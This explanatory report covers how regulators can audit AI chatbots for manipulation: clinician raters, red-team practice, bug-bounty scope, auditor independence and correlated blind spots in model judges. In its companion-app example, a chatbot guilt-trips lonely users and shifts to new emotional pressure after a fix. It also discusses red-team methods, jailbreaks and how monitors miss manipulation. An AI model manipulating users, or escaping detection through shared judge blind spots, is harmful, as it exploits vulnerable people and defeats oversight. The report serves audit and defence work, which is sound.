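An auditor without a university affiliation may use a commercial ethics board, which reviews studies for a fee. In 2008 and 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three of these boards. Its investigators invented a company, a researcher and a surgical product called Adhesiabloc, meant to help women heal after surgery. They forged a CV and a medical licence and falsely claimed that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the product for sale.

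One board, Coast IRB, asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the trial by seven votes to none. It described the product in its minutes as "probably very safe", although it had not seen the animal studies mentioned in the application. A search of the FDA's public database would have shown that the claimed clearance was false. The other two boards asked for so much detail that the investigators gave up. A member of one of these boards called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But Kutz reports that none of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence.

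The investigators also set up their own review board, using a mailbox as its office and advertising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked the board to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery.

Coast had rejected only one of the 356 proposals it reviewed over five years, and its revenue had more than doubled between 2004 and 2008. At a congressional hearing, Representative Bart Stupak accused it of caring more about money than patients' lives. According to BioWorld, Coast replied that no trial sponsor had defrauded it before and that no patient in a trial it had reviewed had suffered serious physical harm. *IRB Caught in GAO Sting is Closing its Doors* (Koustas, 2009) reports that the FDA found several violations and that Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies under the FDA's authority, after which it closed.

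The GAO tested only three boards, chosen partly because they asked for less paperwork, so its results don't show how often paid review fails. Payment alone can't explain the approval, since the two more careful boards also charged fees. A company can keep looking until it finds a lenient board, so a regulator should ask an auditor whether any other committee has turned the study down. The regulator should also ask the committee that approved the study how many proposals it rejects or sends back for major changes.

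### OpenAI's clinician network

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with OpenAI's recent mental health work by writing ideal replies, rating the model's replies or giving advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and judged that the new GPT-5 model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

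One topic, emotional reliance on AI, is close to manipulation. OpenAI uses the term for signs that a user is becoming attached to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. In 507 conversations about this, clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the new model. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, so the figure doesn't describe typical use.

Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Whether that is good agreement depends on how many replies they rejected, which the post does not report. If each clinician rejected half, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, would then be 0.42 to 0.54, but it would be only 0.09 to 0.28 if each rejected a fifth.

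### When psychiatrists disagree

For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 chatbot replies to invented messages from people with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. After practising with the scoring guide for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists rated each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm.

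The psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality they scored. Overall, only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies, and the rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They disagreed most over replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least over replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

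Two psychiatrists scored "boundaries", meaning how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of an AI system, differently because each consistently applied a different rule. One gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 96% of those that the other gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

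Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) found much better agreement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Six clinicians rated how the chatbot handled a user who might be suicidal in 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their form had 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about safety or suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.77. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 75% of cases. When two clinicians disagreed, though, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

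A model judge using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other (0.81). But the four model judges tested missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that the majority called highly dangerous. *VERA-MH* (2026), a later report on the same test, attributes agreement of 0.77 or above between experts and model judges to the test's narrower questions and step-by-step structure.

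The form probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, because people are more consistent when checking whether a chatbot asked a question than when scoring its empathy. But the studies also differed in other ways. Bentley's raters all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that built the test, and may have shared its habits. Jafari's raters saw single replies without the rest of the conversation.

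Agreement also doesn't make a rule right. Jafari and colleagues warn that longer training can produce conformity instead of independent judgment. Six clinicians could all agree that a chatbot gave a crisis number and overlook that it also discouraged the user from calling a friend. Neither study asked clinicians to identify manipulation, so an auditor would have to write and test a new form to do so. The form should name specific behaviours, and the auditor should include raters with different clinical outlooks and report the cases on which they disagree.

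### What clinicians see and what they miss

Clinicians are most useful to an audit when the harm builds up slowly. Some have treated people in relationships with coercive control, in which one partner gradually isolates the other, monitors them and makes them afraid to leave. They might recognise the same pattern in a month of chatbot messages that look mild one at a time. They also know how dependence develops, how agreement can strengthen a delusion, and what to do when a participant is in danger. Engineers can't easily learn this from a list of manipulation tactics. Companies' safeguards may not cover gradual manipulation. A post by OpenAI describes work on risks that become clear only over time, but limits it to self-harm and harm to others.

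But clinicians see people who have sought help or whose families have sought it for them, so they learn little about everyone else. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A psychiatrist who has treated ten of them can explain how the conversations contributed to a particular delusion but can't tell from those cases how often ChatGPT causes one.

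Few clinicians can test a model themselves. In both rating studies, clinicians judged conversations that researchers had generated, so they could find only the problems that the researchers' scenarios brought out. A clinician on an audit team should help write the scenarios and be able to ask for new ones.

Many of the clinicians with the most relevant experience have worked for the companies. Bentley's raters worked on the study as part of their jobs at Spring Health. OpenAI didn't disclose in its post whether it paid its network, but members who wrote ideal replies for ChatGPT would be evaluating their own work if they later audited it. OpenAI also has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, whose members advise the company but don't issue formal conclusions about its products. Before appointing a clinician, a regulator should ask for a list of their past work for AI companies, paid or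 unpaid, and the agreement figures from any chatbot ratings they took part in.

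## What security testers can and cannot supply

Clinicians who rate chatbots mostly judge conversations that someone else has staged, while security testers stage their own, and clients pay them to find failures that nobody thought to list. An auditor of manipulation could borrow the contracts, practical exams and legal protections used in security testing. Security testing is much less useful for estimating how often a failure reaches real users or how badly it hurts them.

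### How a company hires people to attack it

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would. AI companies use "red teaming" more loosely, to mean almost any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave.

The contract first sets the scope, which is the list of systems the testers may attack and those they must leave alone. Rules of engagement cover the testers' conduct, and might, for example, allow them to send staff fake emails but require them to stop and phone a named person if they come across medical records. Someone with authority over the systems signs the authorisation, without which the same work could be a crime.

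The testers rate each flaw for severity, often on the 0-to-10 CVSS scale, which combines how easy the flaw is to exploit with the damage it could do. The client fixes the worst flaws, and the testers retest the repairs by repeating their attacks. The contract also specifies who may learn about the flaws and when.

Testers can prove their skill in practical exams. In the best-known exam, the OSCP, candidates have just under 24 hours to break into computers they have never seen and another day to write a report. CREST, a non-profit body that began in Britain, examines individual testers and separately accredits companies after reviewing their methods. An accredited company can still send a weak team, so clients should check the certificates of the people who will do the work.

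Nobody offers an equivalent exam in finding manipulation, but a regulator could improvise one. It could give candidates two chatbots, one that doesn't manipulate users and one that discourages them from cancelling, but only if they have mentioned living alone. Good candidates would find the manipulation within a few days and would not report any in the other chatbot.

### The EU's rules for testing banks

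The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires major banks, exchanges and insurers to undergo test attacks on their live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU, a testing scheme of the European Central Bank and national authorities. The financial regulator approves the scope and the test plan. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the attack, because security staff who expected it would be more alert than usual. The testers try at least three scenarios over at least 12 weeks, then review the attack step by step with the staff who defended against it. For every finding, the bank must analyse the root cause and name who will fix it.

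An outside red team must meet these requirements:

- The manager has at least five years' experience of red-teaming and penetration testing (searching systems for ways in), and at least two other testers have two years each.
- The team members have taken part in at least five such assignments between them, and their company supplies five references.
- The team understands the bank's business and knows how attackers trick staff as well as computers.
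- The company has insurance that covers negligence and misconduct.

In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who do not meet the requirements if it takes steps to offset the risk, but the regulator can block the contract. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) also rules out a provider whose earlier work for the bank creates a conflict of interest, and strongly recommends a new provider for every test.

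The EU's most significant banks may use only outside testers, according to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. Other institutions may use their own staff if the regulator agrees, but must hire outsiders for every third test. In-house testers must have worked for the institution or its group for at least a year. A team that mixes staff and outsiders counts as in-house. This rule is worth copying, because otherwise an AI company could add two consultants to its own team and advertise the test as external.

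Groups such as FAR.AI already red-team models for the EU AI Office. A regulator hiring such a group for a manipulation audit could adopt most of the bank rules but would need to change the experience requirement. ChatGPT is only four years old, so almost nobody has spent five years testing chatbots for manipulation.

### Trying many routes

An auditor with a checklist might tell a companion chatbot "I'm logging off now" and record whether it objects. A good red-teamer would also try cancelling the subscription, mentioning a new boyfriend, switching to voice or Spanish, and coming back after a month away. The red-teamer would then ask who gains if the chatbot manipulates people. That could be the company, which wants users to stay, or a business customer that has given the model a sales target.

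If testers in a bank test can't get past a barrier, the control team may give them a "leg-up", letting them through so that they can test what lies behind it. An AI company could similarly give testers an account with six months of stored memories. The secrecy of bank tests is also worth copying, because a company that can recognise the auditor's accounts can treat them better than its customers' accounts.

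Security testers usually act as attackers and see what they can make a system do. In a manipulation audit, they have to unlearn this habit and mostly act as ordinary users, who want nothing improper and may never notice anything wrong. A tester who tricks a chatbot into writing a cruel message has shown that its safeguards are weak, but not that it sends such messages to people who simply want company.

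### Legal protection for researchers

Independent researchers do some of the best testing. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that major AI companies' terms of service banned much research into their models' safety. They knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. A researcher who poses as a suicidal teenager to see how a chatbot responds could easily trigger a suspension.

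Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts, and would let them appeal if it did. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or reading their data. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, although Meta and Anthropic were at the time under their own policies.

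OpenAI saw an early draft and widened its safe harbour to include "academic research related to model safety", though its limits remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action, to relax some of their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls.

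CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and may use some of them for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic asks researchers to coordinate with it on when they publish. This is not a veto, but a company could use such coordination to delay an embarrassing result, and the attorneys general wanted evaluators to be free to publish without a company's approval.

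A safe harbour protects careless researchers as well as skilled ones, so an auditor can't cite it as proof of competence. A safe harbour also can't bind prosecutors.

### What companies accept as a flaw

A researcher who finds manipulation may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Ten policies covered harmful output and 12 excluded it. Three covered jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and eight excluded them. Some companies said they excluded AI flaws because nobody could reproduce them consistently or because engineers could not fix them directly.

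OpenAI (2026) launched a separate reward programme for safety problems in March. Reports of outsiders hijacking an AI agent must describe behaviour that can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. For problems outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay case by case if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A chatbot that has learned to make lonely people feel guilty might meet the harm condition, but it would probably fail the remediation condition because no single line of code causes the behaviour.

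Microsoft rates the severity of security flaws in AI systems from low to critical, but classes harmful content only as in or out of scope. Its list of content problems includes encouragement of self-harm and attempts to manipulate public understanding. The list has no category for emotional pressure on an individual user, though Microsoft says it is not exhaustive. The software company Red Hat doesn't count AI safety issues as security vulnerabilities.

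These limits are reasonable for a programme that has to decide quickly whether to pay someone. But a company that says it has no unresolved flaws reported through such a programme has given a regulator almost no evidence about manipulation.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to make reporting easier in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 reporting systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. Their own form has as few as six required fields and can send one report to several companies and public databases. It accepts any AI flaw, including one that has not yet hurt anyone, so a researcher could use it to report manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but that does not oblige them to act on the reports they receive.

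### A software flaw and a manipulative pattern

Suppose a tester finds that one customer of a companion app can open another customer's chats. The tester demonstrates this with two accounts, and the attack works in all ten attempts. An engineer adds the missing permission check, and the tester's next attempt fails. Everyone agrees that the flaw was serious and is now fixed.

The same tester then spends five weeks using the app as a lonely person would. In the second week, the tester mentions a quarrel with a sister. By the fifth, the chatbot brings up the quarrel whenever the tester plans to see her.

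The company asks the tester to reproduce the problem. Colleagues repeat the five weeks with 20 new accounts, but the chatbot's replies are partly random, so the conversations soon diverge. The pattern returns in three of the 20, or 15%, but with so few accounts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. In another 20 accounts, whose users have busy social lives, the pattern never appears. The chatbot may do this only to lonely people, or the difference may be chance. If both groups were equally at risk, all three cases would still fall in one group about 23% of the time.

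The company now instructs the chatbot never to criticise a user's relatives. The chatbot stops mentioning the sister but starts describing how empty its evenings are without the user. In the *FIGS* tests, a prompt that made Gemini less sycophantic similarly made it worse at handling users' feelings. The retest therefore has to look for new kinds of pressure as well as the old one. For the old one alone, the testers need 19 five-week runs in which it never appears to be 95% confident that it now occurs in less than 15% of runs, and far more to show that the rate is below 1%.

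The companion app is hard to test mainly because its testers can only estimate how often it manipulates users, and that rate depends on who the user is. Bank testers also work for months, but they finish with a definite answer, such as whether they reached the payment system.

### Building a severity scale

A scale for manipulation might multiply three numbers:

severity = f × e × v

Here f is the number of users per million who encounter the pattern in a month, e is the share of those users who then make a decision that harms them, and v is a weight for how vulnerable they are.

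Suppose a chatbot praises weak business plans to 200,000 users per million, and one in 1,000 of them makes a costly decision as a result. With a weight of 1 for ordinary adults, the score is 200,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 200. Suppose it also discourages ten users in a crisis from phoning a friend, and half of them don't call. With a weight of 10 for people in crisis, the score is 10 × 0.5 × 10 = 50. On this scale, flattery is four times as severe, which few people would accept. Discouraging the calls scores higher only if the weight for people in crisis exceeds 40, and no experiment can establish whether the weight should be that high.

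The formula treats a lost deposit and a death as the same kind of harm unless the weight distinguishes them. It can also count vulnerability twice, because vulnerable people may already be more likely to make the harmful decision. Manipulation that fails scores zero, even though it was still wrong to use a guilt trip on the woman who ignored it and left for dinner.

Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that sycophancy may look minor for each user and still be severe across society. *FLARE-AI* therefore asks for separate ratings of the harm to individuals and to society. An auditor could go further and publish frequency, effect and user vulnerability side by side without multiplying them. Rating any pattern that could plausibly contribute to a suicide as critical, however rare it is, would also help. The regulator should fix such rules before testing starts, or the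 company can argue for whichever ones suit the results.

### What a red team's result can prove

A red team can show that an AI system is capable of a particular behavior. If a company says its chatbot never discourages users from leaving, one genuine transcript of it doing so disproves the claim. The transcript also gives a statistician a specific behavior to look for in the chat records.

Red-teaming can show that an AI system is able to manipulate users, but not how often it does. If 40 of a red team's 200 attempts succeed, the 20% reflects the testers' skill and persistence as well as the product, because they were looking for failures. Estimating the rate among customers requires a random sample of them. Failing to find manipulation is also only weak evidence that the product is safe, because the testers may have tried the wrong approaches.

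How many customers will see a manipulative reply depends on what the tester typed to get it. Few will ever see a guilt trip that took 60 carefully planned messages to produce, but thousands may see one every evening if all it took was "good night, I'm going to bed". Testers should therefore hand over the full record of every attempt, including the ones that failed.

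## How to judge whether an auditor is independent

Accountants, privacy assessors, clinicians and security testers often take their fee from the company they examine, and nearly all of them will describe themselves as independent. Rather than rely on that description, a regulator can use contracts, invoices and employment records to check their arrangements with the company.

| Question | What to request | What should cause concern |
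|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The list of candidates and the reasons for the choice | The company approached several firms and took the one with the gentlest plan |
| Who pays, and how much? | The fee agreement and an estimate of what the tests cost | The fee depends on the result or is too low to cover the work |
| Who sets the scope? | Every draft of the audit plan | The company removed a product, a group of users or a test |
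| Who can edit or block the report? | The confidentiality and publication clauses | The company can do more than correct facts and protect trade secrets |
| What other business or careers link the two sides? | Past and planned sales, jobs and shareholdings, for the firm and each team member | The lead auditor used to work on the product or is applying for a job at the company |
| Who can dismiss the auditor? | The termination clause | The company can end the contract without the regulator's consent |

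A worrying answer means that outsiders can't tell whether the audit was honest or lenient. It doesn't prove that the audit is wrong, because honest people sometimes work under bad contracts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements matter comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a different way of hiring auditors, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

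Since 1996, Gujarat had required many highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the pollution in their smoke and waste water. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

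The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For a random half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

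Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks at the same plants found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though a suspicious number of readings still fell just below the limit.

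Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The firms had the same staff and equipment in both cases, so the false reports came largely from how plants hired auditors rather than from a lack of skill.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the economists' research network. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

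The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for every plant in the new system. J-PAL reports that Gujarat has assigned auditors at random across the state since 2015, using software that gives the regulator and the auditors no say in the assignments. Plants pay for the audits again, but at a fixed price.

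### How far the experiment applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, but AI regulators can probably still learn from what failed in Gujarat. The state already had certificates, rotation and penalties for false reports, yet its auditors still invented readings. A regulator who checks only an AI auditor's qualifications could get the same result.

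The fee is also easy to check. An experiment to distinguish a 25% rate of changed beliefs from a 20% rate needs about 2,180 participants, as calculated earlier. At $15 each, they would cost almost $33,000, excluding study design and analysis. If an auditor offers to do the whole study for $20,000, someone should ask what work the auditor plans to leave out.

Random assignment is harder to copy for AI audits. Gujarat had about 40 audit firms to choose from, but very few teams can test a chatbot for manipulation, and some of those have already worked for the company being audited. A regulator with three qualified candidates gains little from picking one at random. It can still choose the auditor itself and let the company object in writing, with reasons.

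Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because two people can measure the same chimney. A second team could similarly rerun part of a test that uses staged conversations. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 conversations and reports manipulation in 50, or 5%. A second team repeats a random 200 and finds it in 20, or 10%. If both teams were measuring the same thing equally well, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so the regulator should ask for an explanation.

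An AI auditor who wants to please a client can do so without fabricating results, by choosing mild scenarios or a narrow definition of manipulation. A second team that reran the same scenarios would get the same reassuring result, so it should also write some scenarios of its own.

Paying auditors of manipulation a bonus for accuracy could do harm, because they would earn it by matching another team's opinion. The Gujarat auditors earned more by matching a physical measurement. The three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies so differently could have raised their agreement by setting aside their own judgment.

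The plants cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on accurate readings. If no authority will act on an audit of a chatbot, an independent auditor can still inform the public, but the company may have little reason to change the product.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In Gujarat, auditors had a legal right to do their work, but outsiders who study technology companies usually need the companies' permission. One large project has shown how much a company can influence research without changing the findings.

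In 2020 Meta and a team of 17 academics began studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US election. With users' consent, they changed some feeds for three months, for example by showing posts chronologically instead of ranking them with Meta's algorithm. The changes strongly affected what people saw but did not measurably change their political attitudes.

The academics had negotiated real protections. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over each paper. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social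 Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence".

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who attended about 350 online meetings and did 41 interviews. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Wagner called the studies rigorous and trustworthy but concluded they were not a model for future collaborations, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained the phrase in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

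Some academics wanted to design new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta refused. The academics could check the code, but they never had the raw data on their own computers. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One group asked for network data, which shows who follows whom, and was told no. After *Science* had accepted the group's paper, a Meta researcher said the group could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

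Meta also influenced the order of the work. It recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and its researchers had told Wagner that they expected those papers to find the smallest effects. The order also had an innocent reason, because experiments are quicker to analyse. But the first headlines largely cleared Facebook, and Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, cited the papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Both *Science* and Wagner thought the company's statement went too far.

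The academics also have a strong case. Wagner agrees that they could not have done these studies without Meta, and that they made the decision when they and Meta disagreed about methods. When Meta wanted to publish Clegg's statement before the papers came out, the academics objected and Meta waited.

Their protections did not cover changes to the product. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during one of the experiments, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. The experiment's published paper did not mention these changes when it reported that people with the ordinary feed saw 40.9% less untrustworthy content than people with the time-ordered one. Using a different dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news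 views fell by about 24% during roughly the same period, so the emergency changes may explain much of the difference. They warn that a company could try to influence an experiment in this way if it knew that researchers were watching, though they don't accuse Meta of doing so.

An AI company could similarly make its chatbot less clingy during an audit. The contract should require the company to report every change to the model, system prompt and safeguards during the tests, and the auditor should keep a few undisclosed accounts to check for unreported changes. The auditor should also avoid relying on the company's own definitions. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, part of an academic dispute over the Meta project, objects that researchers who use a platform's classifiers and categories produce findings that others can't replicate. An auditor who used a company's own manipulation detector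 would have the same problem.

### Safeguards when the company pays

Until a law requires otherwise, most AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to limit the harm this does to auditors' independence. It recommends that outside auditors use confidential information to check the safety and security claims of the most advanced AI developers. One of its four risk categories includes addiction to AI and help with self-harm, and manipulation would fit there.

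One proposal is to require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which is useful but weak on its own. In Gujarat, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all knew who paid the auditors, and they all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

Standard terms of engagement would do more, because a company could no longer pick an auditor for accepting a narrower scope or stricter limits on disclosure. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and criteria. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but could not influence the conclusions. A regulator can check whether the company influenced them by asking for the draft it saw, its comments and the final report.

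They recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in both directions. An auditor who recently left OpenAI may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues, and one who hopes to work there soon has an even stronger reason to be lenient. The same period should apply to consulting work and shares, because a company could otherwise use them to pay auditors.

Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternative ways to pay auditors that would make them depend less on the companies they audit. One option is a central fund like Gujarat's, which AI companies could pay into through a levy. An insurer could also hire the auditor. The insurer would want to know about expensive risks, but it might care little about manipulation that harms users without leading to claims.

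The proposal also includes a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the PCAOB in American accounting. This body could withdraw a firm's accreditation, whereas today an AI evaluator that does poor work risks only its reputation.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company itself. At AAL-4, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

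An auditor with no ties to a company can still give only weak assurance if the company controls what the auditor sees. A regulator should therefore ask for the assurance level as well as the answers about independence. It should also consider that some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might benefit from a larger market for audits.

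### Auditors with no contract

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that safeguards of this kind can't resolve the conflict. It counts oversight as external only if the people doing it have no job or contract with the company, which rules out hired consultants. It cites an audit of HireVue, which sells hiring software, as a case where the client's role in publication left the public with a distorted account.

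They also argue that a company's own auditors tend to address the worries of customers and regulators, while outsiders often start from the people a system harms. For years, the US government's regular tests of facial recognition did not compare demographic groups. After an outside project, Gender Shades, drew attention to the problem, the government's testers found that misidentification could be up to 100 times as common for Asian and African American people as for white men. Amnesty International's work on TikTok's feed, described earlier, is an example closer to psychological manipulation.

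Outside auditors seldom see internal data, and companies have sometimes threatened them with lawsuits or anti-hacking laws. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes Raji's solution for the US. A national system for reporting incidents would help determine what to audit, and an oversight board would certify auditors and set standards. The auditors would then get a company's data through a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission, without needing the company's goodwill. Raji concedes that the field still has no professional code of conduct or agreed standard for a thorough audit.

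Auditors who have no contract with the company aren't necessarily neutral either. A campaign group may need alarming results to raise money, and an expert who testifies for people suing OpenAI also has a paying client. Both can do excellent work, but a regulator should ask them the six questions about their own funders.

Auditors without a contract with the AI company can already test for manipulation by staging conversations through ordinary accounts and recruiting people for experiments. They can't study a representative sample of real chats unless the company or a regulator provides it.

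### When the auditor's AI shares the chatbot's blind spots

Even an auditor with no personal or financial ties to a company may rely on its technology. If the auditor uses a model from the same family as the chatbot to detect manipulative replies, the two models may have learned the same faults. For example, if both learned to treat constant praise as polite, the chatbot could flatter its users and the auditor's model could fail to flag it.

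*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence on three scales instead of declaring it present or absent. The grades are designed for audits of AI agents but also suit chatbots. The "principal" is whoever controls the auditor, and the "substrate" is the set of technical components an AI system depends on.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
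|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | The auditor's AI uses the same model, safeguards and tools | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | A different version of the model, with shared tools or safeguards | Ordinary logs that the provider could alter |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools | Signed logs that reveal later changes |
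| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with a right of access | No shared trained components, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware that also guards against fabrication |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If a state appoints and pays an auditor (3) who uses the chatbot's own model as the judge (0) and works from the company's ordinary logs (1), the audit gets a 0. If the company won't disclose which model the chatbot uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. The substrate scale covers only AI components, so the auditor can avoid the problem for any important finding by having people recheck it.

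To see how much a shared blind spot matters, suppose the company's own judge misses a share p₁ of manipulative replies and the auditor's judge misses a share p₂. If the misses are unrelated, both judges miss a given reply with probability p₁p₂. If they are related, with a correlation of r, the probability is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so the square root is the product of the two events' standard deviations. Multiplying that product by the correlation gives the covariance, which is how far the joint probability exceeds p₁p₂.

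If each judge misses 20%, the square root is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If their errors are unrelated, both judges miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of manipulative replies. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. Out of 1,000 manipulative replies, the company's judge misses 200. The auditor's judge would catch 160 of those if the errors were unrelated, but only 80 at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1 it would catch none, even though it would still find 80% of manipulative replies overall and score well on an ordinary accuracy check.

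An auditor can estimate the correlation between two judges' misses from a human-labelled sample. Suppose human raters identify 500 manipulative replies, each judge misses 100 of them, and both miss the same 60. The joint miss rate is 60/500 = 12%, so the correlation is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. A regulator should ask for this number whenever a company and its auditor both rely on model judges.

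Adding judges helps less than it seems. n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.44. Using another vendor's model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Some replies are also hard for every judge to classify, even judges with no components in common.

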